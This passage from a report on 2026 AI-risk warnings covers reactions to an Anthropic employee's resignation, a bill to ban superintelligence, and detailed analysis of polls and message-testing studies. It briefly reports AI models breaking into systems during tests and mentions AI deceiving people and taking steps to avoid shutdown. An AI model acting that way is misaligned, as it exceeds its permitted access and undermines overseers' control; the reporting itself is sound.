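Forlini complained that Coxon's post was vague and contained no documents, emails or specific examples. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no new information. Forlini also complained that Coxon offered no remedy, which overlooks his suggestion of a temporary ban, but the criticism about evidence is right. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was afraid that it would have to.

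Coxon's post is better understood as testimony about what people inside the companies believe. That testimony was well supported, since Hubinger and Marks said the same under their own names, but this does not show that the beliefs are correct. Lambert accepts that Coxon was sincere, but thinks that many employees of the leading companies are out of touch and that their surroundings distort their judgement. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the risk of disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

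Security experts also wanted to discuss more immediate problems. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reported in Scientific American that they thought the incidents on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that the incidents had "generally been security incidents". If the immediate danger is that AI agents get into systems they should not touch, better security is an easier place to start than alignment, which he admitted looks much harder.

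Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring. She warned that thousands of AI agents working together could eventually get through existing defences. Those defences were developed against human attackers, who cannot work around the clock.

Anthropic's view of its incidents also changed. In July, it had described three break-ins by its models mainly as operational failures, because staff had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic then found a fourth case, and in the week Coxon resigned, it gave more attention to the models' own recklessness.

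Dinaburg's advice is sound for systems people can still contain, and following it doesn't require believing in extinction risk. But Coxon mainly feared future systems that could defeat such measures.

### The politicians

On 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Walker (2026) reported at the time, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, that Sanders cited the Hugging Face incident. Coxon therefore did not cause the bill, although its full text came out only on 23 September, when far more people were paying attention.

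Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main provisions:

- **A ban** on developing or deploying superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
- **A pause** in advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules and a way of reviewing models.
- **A cabinet-level agency** to monitor the most advanced systems, see that developers remove dangerous abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
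- **A foreign policy** of seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that could easily be modified to do so, and AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Researchers generally call a system that only matches human performance artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the ban could apply to a product already on sale.

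The bill also goes further than FLI's 2025 statement because it would make the ban permanent, while the statement would lift it once scientists and the public agreed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several current employees of AI companies still endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

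The post had a clearer effect on a Senate inquiry. On 10 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He sent the company 16 questions and called it reckless for continuing its tests after noticing the models' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Hawley used the recent warnings about existential risk to support his case (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Another Republican, Ted Cruz, called the risk "scary as hell".

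AI was also a main subject when the United Nations General Assembly opened later that month. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by FLI, describes three days of warnings and promises. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel said that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Cappelletti reported that Trump also told the assembly AI would be renamed "super intelligence". On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

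Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted laws. He called on every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on the most dangerous abilities (above all self-improvement), and shut out companies that did not meet basic safety requirements. Only a small part of this concerns superintelligence directly. As in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, FLI combined its greatest fear, superintelligence, with rules that governments already apply to other industries.

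The Hugging Face incident probably did more than Coxon's resignation to put AI on the UN's agenda. The scientific panel's warning followed the incident, and FLI's account of the week does not mention the resignation.

### October and November

Nearly all of the roughly 169 million views that Coxon's post had by 13 September came in the first two days. It had about 115 million views on 9 September and 159 million on 10 September.

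Governments and companies stayed with the subject for longer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in late September that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and in mid-October that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. On 5 November, after the US midterm elections, FLI issued a statement on the Senate results titled "The pro-human movement is winning".

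FLI had an obvious interest in that interpretation, because it had spent the year advertising in states with Senate elections. An AI company and a safety newsletter would also have had plenty to write about AI that autumn without Coxon. Their output is good evidence that the risk remained an active issue in Washington, but weak evidence about whether the people who saw his post were still thinking about it two months later.

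## What does the public believe about AI risk?

In 2026 polls that asked Americans whether AI might end humanity, the share who gave worried answers ranged from 27 to 73 per cent. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. Far fewer people count AI among the issues that matter most to them than say they are worried about it.

### The polls of September and October 2026

In the week after Coxon's post, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. News reports rounded the total of 63 per cent up to about two thirds. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, added that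 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's headline overstates the result, because people who see a moderate risk are not necessarily terrified.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found a higher figure, with 73 per cent of Americans either very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73 per cent may therefore have been thinking of a war or an engineered disease rather than the loss of control that the institutes mainly warn about.

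Since 2023, YouGov has asked people whether they worry about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share of liberals who worry had risen from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain that month, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

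Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent said so, while 27 per cent found the pace about right and 8 per cent found it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

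Support for stopping altogether is weaker. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Of Quinnipiac's four options, 47 per cent chose slowing down, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent preferred a pause and 31 per cent preferred carrying on. Some of that 48 per cent would probably have chosen a slowdown if Public First had offered one.

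### "Concerned", "likely" and "a moderate risk"

In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of Americans from 31 March to 2 April, 45 per cent were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (18 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned). Two months later, the American magazine The Argument asked voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and only 27 per cent said it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

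These results could have come from a public whose opinion had not changed. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will destroy humanity. If The Argument asks her whether this is likely, she has to say no, because she thinks it probably won't happen. If Public First asks her how big the risk is, she may well call it moderate or significant, because one in ten is a high chance of everybody dying. She would look worried in only one of the two polls. Hubinger publicly put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. If his exact figure were 15 per cent, he too could not honestly call extinction likely.

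The word "concerned" is vague because it combines how probable people think an event is with how bad they think it would be. Of two people who both put the chance at one in a thousand, one may say they are "not at all concerned" because the odds are low, and the other "very concerned" because the stakes are high.

The answer options also affect the results. YouGov let people say they were not sure, and 18 per cent did, while only 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the unsure raises YouGov's 45 per cent to 54 per cent. The remaining gap with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent could come from the events of the summer, or from the wording, since it is easier to agree that AI could "potentially threaten" survival than to worry that it "will cause the end" of the human race.

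Polls from 2023 suggest that the wording of a question alone can have a large effect on the answers. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in August 2023 YouGov found that 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults that November how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, 43 per cent said they were concerned. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in three months.

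An organisation that wants a particular result can choose wording that favours it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned the firm Bryson Gillette to poll 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of these, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. About two weeks after the poll, the institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which contains almost the same condition.

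FLI's 64 per cent combines people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe with people who would never accept it. Its 5 per cent is low partly because few people will choose anything described as unregulated. The independent polls of 2026 support FLI's general conclusion that the public wants more caution, but they had no questions specifically about superintelligence, so they cannot confirm its figures.

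Demand Progress, another campaign group, asked a more leading question. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63 per cent agreed that people could soon use AI in dangerous ways, but the question included weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples, which gave respondents who had never thought about the subject two good reasons to agree.

| Poll | Date | People asked | Answer | Share |
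|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | June 2025 | About 2,000 in each of five countries | Confident that AI will benefit humanity | 31% |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or never | 64% |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
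| Jain, for The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| YouGov | September 2026 | US liberals and conservatives | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% and 44% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | "Most" |
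| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | Published 8 October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

### Has concern grown?

Comparing answers to the same question over time is the best way to avoid the problem of wording. Our World in Data notes that such data on AI are rare, but YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race. In April 2023, shortly after FLI's pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 adults, and 46 per cent were concerned. The figure fell to 43 per cent that November and 36 per cent in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, then rose to 45 per cent in spring 2026.

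After three years of letters, books and campaigns, Americans were no more worried about extinction than at the start. The institutes may have kept worry from falling further, but the polls cannot show whether they did. The temporary dip in worry fits a wider pattern. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults.

The share of Americans who were confident that AI would act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

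Other polls from 2026 also show a gap between the parties. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call it "almost certain".

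One possible reason is that people adopt the views of their own party's leaders. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that they tend to do this on polarised issues. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, while Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. But conservatives were no less worried in September 2026 than in 2023, so the gap in YouGov's figures opened because liberals became more worried. Some of them may distrust AI because the Trump administration promotes it.

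This is a danger for FLI, whose coalition needs support from both parties. For now, the parties disagree less about what to do. In the Rutgers survey, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

### Worried, but about other things first

In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not name it, and they made up nearly all of the voters who thought extinction likely.

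The headline on Jain's report, that these voters "don't care", is too strong. A voter allowed to name only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care, and the results won't include her third choice. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone might reasonably put it first, so the result still needs an explanation.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that only 7 per cent of Americans expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be very positive. Ignorance of AI does not explain this well, since 78 per cent had heard at least a moderate amount about it.

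The Seismic Foundation found the same gap in June 2025 in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that women and people on lower incomes worried more about AI's effects than others. Richer people were more optimistic about AI and trusted existing institutions more, which suggests that some people's distrust of AI is part of a wider distrust of those in charge.

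It is not clear whether AI became more important to the public after September 2026. The Argument's poll came three months before Coxon's post, and the main questions in the autumn polls measured concern rather than importance. The indirect evidence is mixed. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centres had become prominent in major election races, so one part of the subject was clearly influencing politics. But 53 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in late September that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The warnings may have made people more afraid for humanity without changing how they thought AI would affect their own lives.

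### How people think about extinction

People may put other issues first because they think extinction is very unlikely, or not especially bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies from between 2022 and 2024 that tested such explanations. The questions covered extinction from any cause, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

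About two thirds of the American participants thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, about 7 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The median American estimate of its probability was 5 per cent, close to the 6 per cent that 80 experts had given in an earlier survey. The median among 143 Chinese participants was 15 per cent, though the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. Of the Americans, 92 per cent said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly.

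Most people thought extinction was bad, possible and at least partly preventable. When the researchers asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But when a different group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower. The first question measured something like concern and the second something like salience, and polls about AI show the same difference between the two.

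The researchers then asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Most people's own estimates were well below their thresholds, so they were consistent in putting other issues first.

If that were their real reason, lowering the threshold should change their priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which made extinction look much worse by comparison. Their median threshold was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the other half, but they gave extinction no more priority over health care, education and similar issues than the other half did.

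A second experiment taught people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, a method that makes even an unlikely extinction look very important. After 10 to 15 minutes of training, most participants could apply the method correctly. The training did not raise the priority they gave to extinction either. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without the training.

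Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and may not follow from their stated beliefs about probability. If so, a campaign could convince voters that AI is more dangerous than they thought and still leave it near the bottom of their list of priorities. But the participants came from online panels, several of the samples were small, and a short exercise is a weak substitute for months of news about real incidents. The researchers also did not closely examine whether people feel a stronger duty to those suffering now.

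### How far people trust AI scientists

Many of the people who issue these warnings are AI scientists, so their reputation matters. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared how Americans rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Each survey included more than 1,500 people from a nationally representative panel, and each group was scored from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities.

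| Quality (a higher score is more favourable) | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Preventing fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

AI scientists scored only a little lower on competence but much lower on trustworthiness and shared values. Their lowest score was for avoiding unintended consequences. People seem to think that AI scientists are technically competent but may still cause unintended harm. Russell and Bengio have been saying something similar about their own field.

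Ratings of AI scientists also depended less on politics. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the difference for AI scientists was only 0.28 points in 2025, down from 0.48 in 2024. Party differences in 2026 may have changed this.

Low trust could weaken a warning from an AI scientist, or it could make the warning more believable because it confirms what people already suspect. Walter and colleagues did not ask separately about scientists who warn of danger, so their study cannot settle this. People trust the heads of AI companies even less, but the autumn polls suggest that they can still believe a company head who admits that his product is dangerous. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of those in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what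 they say, and only 26 per cent called the warnings marketing.

### What people misjudge or leave vague

More people worry about present harms than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 81 per cent were concerned about misleading deepfakes and 81 per cent about the erosion of privacy. In a Fox News poll that month, 63 per cent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56 per cent said it hurts job creation (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026). People are also more likely to name other causes of extinction than AI. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic.

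People may be right to put nuclear war first, and experts disagree about AI. Hatz and colleagues describe one comparison in which American voters rated large-scale risks from AI as more probable than AI experts did. At least on that measure, getting the public to agree with the average expert would mean reassuring people.

FLI's poll included a short test of what people know about AI's current abilities. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to take steps to avoid a shutdown. People who scored well were more likely than others to think that the risks are a good reason not to develop very advanced AI. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, concern about extinction was also higher, at 49 per cent, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. The YouGov result is weaker evidence that knowledge and concern go together,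 because the Rutgers survey suggests that people are poor judges of their own knowledge of AI.

Beliefs about the future of AI are harder to reconcile. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 54 per cent thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. But when the same survey asked about particular kinds of work, people expected little progress. Twenty-six per cent thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and 28 per cent thought it would be in ten years' time. For writing software, the figures were 34 and 37 per cent.

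The warnings from Hinton, Amodei and the institutes depend on AI improving quickly. Many Americans seem to accept that machines will surpass them eventually but do not expect much to change within a decade. This may be one reason they can take the danger seriously without considering it urgent.

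## Which messages change what people think?

A poll can show that people are worried about AI, but not what would make them more or less worried. To find out, researchers show people a message and then ask for their opinions. The best method is a survey experiment, which assigns messages to people at random. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the messages. Some researchers instead question the same people before and after a single message, which is simpler, but people can change an answer because they have forgotten their first one or because they think they are supposed to.

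### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, and the audience filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

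Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

The median makes the change look three times as large because people answered by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent or 60 to 80 per cent. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle answer, the 45th when all 89 are put in order. It was in the 40 to 60 range before the talk, counted as 50, and in the 60 to 80 range afterwards, counted as 70. Even a move from 59 to 61 per cent in the middle person's opinion would have raised the reported median from 50 to 70.

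The mean answer of the 89 people rose by 6.4 points in an hour, which is a real but modest change. The mean would rise by about as much if 28 of them each moved up by one 20-point range and the other 61 stayed where they were.

People who had known little about the subject moved furthest. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
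|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that the experts had heard Soares's arguments before. Only two of the experts changed their answers. People also rated their earlier familiarity after the talk, when an hour of new arguments may have convinced some that they had known very little.

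The study has larger weaknesses. The audience chose to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and their median answer beforehand was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers asked nearly the same question in 2023. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed with the 2023 CAIS statement on extinction. Soares, who gave the talk, is one of the study's two authors and wants the message to work. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 35 people who changed their answers would have done so after an hour-long talk about something else.

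### Short arguments and a placebo

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggest that the number could be large. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds in 2024 that surveyed about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants gave their p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, said how compelling they found it, and gave their p(doom) again.

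In the first round, counterarguments appeared under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it, and 12 did not change it. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, yet its estimates rose, possibly because Soares was there to answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed testing this by printing a reply under each counterargument. The comparison can only suggest this explanation, because the Harvard audience differed from AI Impacts' participants in many other ways.

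One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. AI Impacts presented it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the real arguments did worse than the placebo at raising people's estimates of the risk. Participants also rated the placebo the third most compelling argument, perhaps because they were judging it as an argument about music. One person rated another argument four out of five and then cut their p(doom) from 26 per cent to zero. Campaigners therefore can't tell whether a message has changed anyone's mind by asking a test audience whether it is convincing.

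Even the answer format affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "under 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made small numbers seem normal.

The argument that experts are worried, which most open letters also rely on, did worst. But AI Impacts' version gave 5 per cent as an example of the experts' estimates, while the participants' own estimates had a median of 11 per cent and an average of 24, so many of them would have found the experts' figure reassuring. The result does not show that a warning from Hinton or Bengio would fail, but it does suggest that campaigners who want to raise the alarm should be careful about quoting the typical expert's estimate.

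The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control, for example because people build catastrophic tools or everything happens too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival to humanity ranked lower. With eleven arguments and 500 people, only about 45 would have read each one, so the exact order could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts itself calls the work "small and scrappy".

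### Longer articles

In a much larger experiment, published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers randomly divided about 3,000 Americans into three groups in May 2024. All the participants read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group read nothing more, another read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health, jobs, public safety and education, and the third read one of the same length on its risks in those areas. Everyone then answered questions on scales from one to seven.

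The article on risks made people's expectations of AI 0.8 points more negative than those of the group with no article, while the article on benefits made them only 0.4 points more positive. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by about 0.2 points and left readers with less faith in science generally. The benefits article did not lower support for regulation.

This is good evidence that a single article can change opinions of AI, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't show whether warnings of extinction have the same effect, because the risk article dealt with serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. That article also contained so many complaints that nobody can tell which of them changed people's opinions. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this check to the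 group that read no article, so that group may have contained more people who were rushing.

An earlier experiment mentioned extinction, but only in passing. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) gave some people a sentence about AI making people safer and solving the world's problems, and others a sentence saying that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among people given the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent among those given the frightening one, and 58 per cent among those given neither. Pictures of menacing film robots did not change support, but the experiment did not test Russell's complaint that such pictures make the danger look like fiction.

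*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the study that used material most like what the institutes publish. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they thought much worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. But the results were inconclusive on whether they had become more afraid of humans losing control of AI, the danger the institutes most want people to understand. Their opinions on whether AI would replace workers hardly changed.

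Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier answers. For safety testing and loss of control, the questions before and after were different, which may explain part of any change. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable, because the question was the same both times and the change was very clear.

These 97 readers took part in a side test. In the main experiment, 718 other people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of the articles described the software in human terms, for instance as thinking and making decisions, and half avoided such terms. The wording made little or no difference to what readers believed. Critics have long complained that human terms mislead the public about AI, and years of reading them might still do so. But in a single leaflet, the information about the danger probably matters more than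 whether the software is described in human terms.

Campaigners sometimes share much higher figures. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79 per cent said they were more concerned after reading for about three minutes. He asked only afterwards whether the text had changed their opinion, so some may have said yes to be polite, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and relatives. A story about gradually losing control did best and an explanation of how AI systems take their goals literally did worst, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

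### Ranking the dangers

Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with other dangers, which none of the studies above did, in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

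They used best-worst scoring, also called maximum difference scaling. In each round, a respondent sees a few messages and picks the most and the least compelling. In this invented example, ten people each see the same four messages and choose as follows.

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
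| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.4 |

A score of zero means that people picked a message as the best exactly as often as the worst. Two choices give researchers the order of five of the six possible pairs of messages. If someone picks jobs as best and extinction as worst, for example, only the order of children and weapons is unknown. The method also prevents people from calling every message very important, as they often do when they rate messages one by one.

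Best-worst scoring shows which messages people prefer, but not whether the highest-scoring message changes anyone's mind or whether the lowest-scoring one fails to. The four scores in the table always add up to zero, because every choice of a best message comes with a choice of a worst one. If all four messages would get everyone in one town to sign a petition, and none would get anyone in another town to sign, the two towns would still have identical scores as long as their residents ranked the messages in the same order.

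In the real test, each person made 15 such choices from four messages at a time, so the average message came up about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Weapons came next, while people more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most population groups, but adults aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

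Three messages are a small sample for a theme. One line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," lowered the mental health average from about zero to well below zero. A better or worse line about extinction could also have changed that theme's average, though probably not enough for it to overtake jobs.

The message about weapons did well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, even though an attack with them could also kill enormous numbers of people. So people did not seem to object to hearing about disasters as such. They may have found it easier to picture a weapon than a machine taking over.

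Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about existential risk failed. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and they pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the researchers admit they have no direct evidence that any of them applies to warnings about AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities.

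In their own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Children may therefore be a more useful subject for a campaign, even though jobs scored higher. The three messages about children also did about equally well, so wording seems to matter less for that subject.

### Company heads and a real incident

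In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to persuade people to take catastrophic risk seriously, but its first attempt failed with half of them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen so researchers can see which sentences they like.

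In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about it. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of a catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

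Engagious changed other things at the same time, any of which could have helped. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious does not give the number of participants or say who commissioned the work, and focus groups are usually too small to represent the public.

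Still, the advantage of a real event fits other evidence. The security experts who spoke to Hall also preferred to argue from documented incidents. A listener can accept that the break-in happened without trusting anyone's prediction, while the force of a warning from Altman depends on the listener's opinion of him. The advantage is harder to reconcile with national polls. If the incident persuaded conservatives, their fear of AI ending humanity should have grown, but YouGov found it no higher in September 2026 than in 2023. Perhaps too few conservatives had heard about the incident in detail, or perhaps their own party's leaders influenced them more.

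Conservatives may respond better to other messengers than to company heads. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, voters rated quotations about AI. They agreed most with one from Pope Leo, then one from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, and least with one from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who champions rapid progress in AI. But the three had said different things, so voters may have been judging the words more than the speaker.

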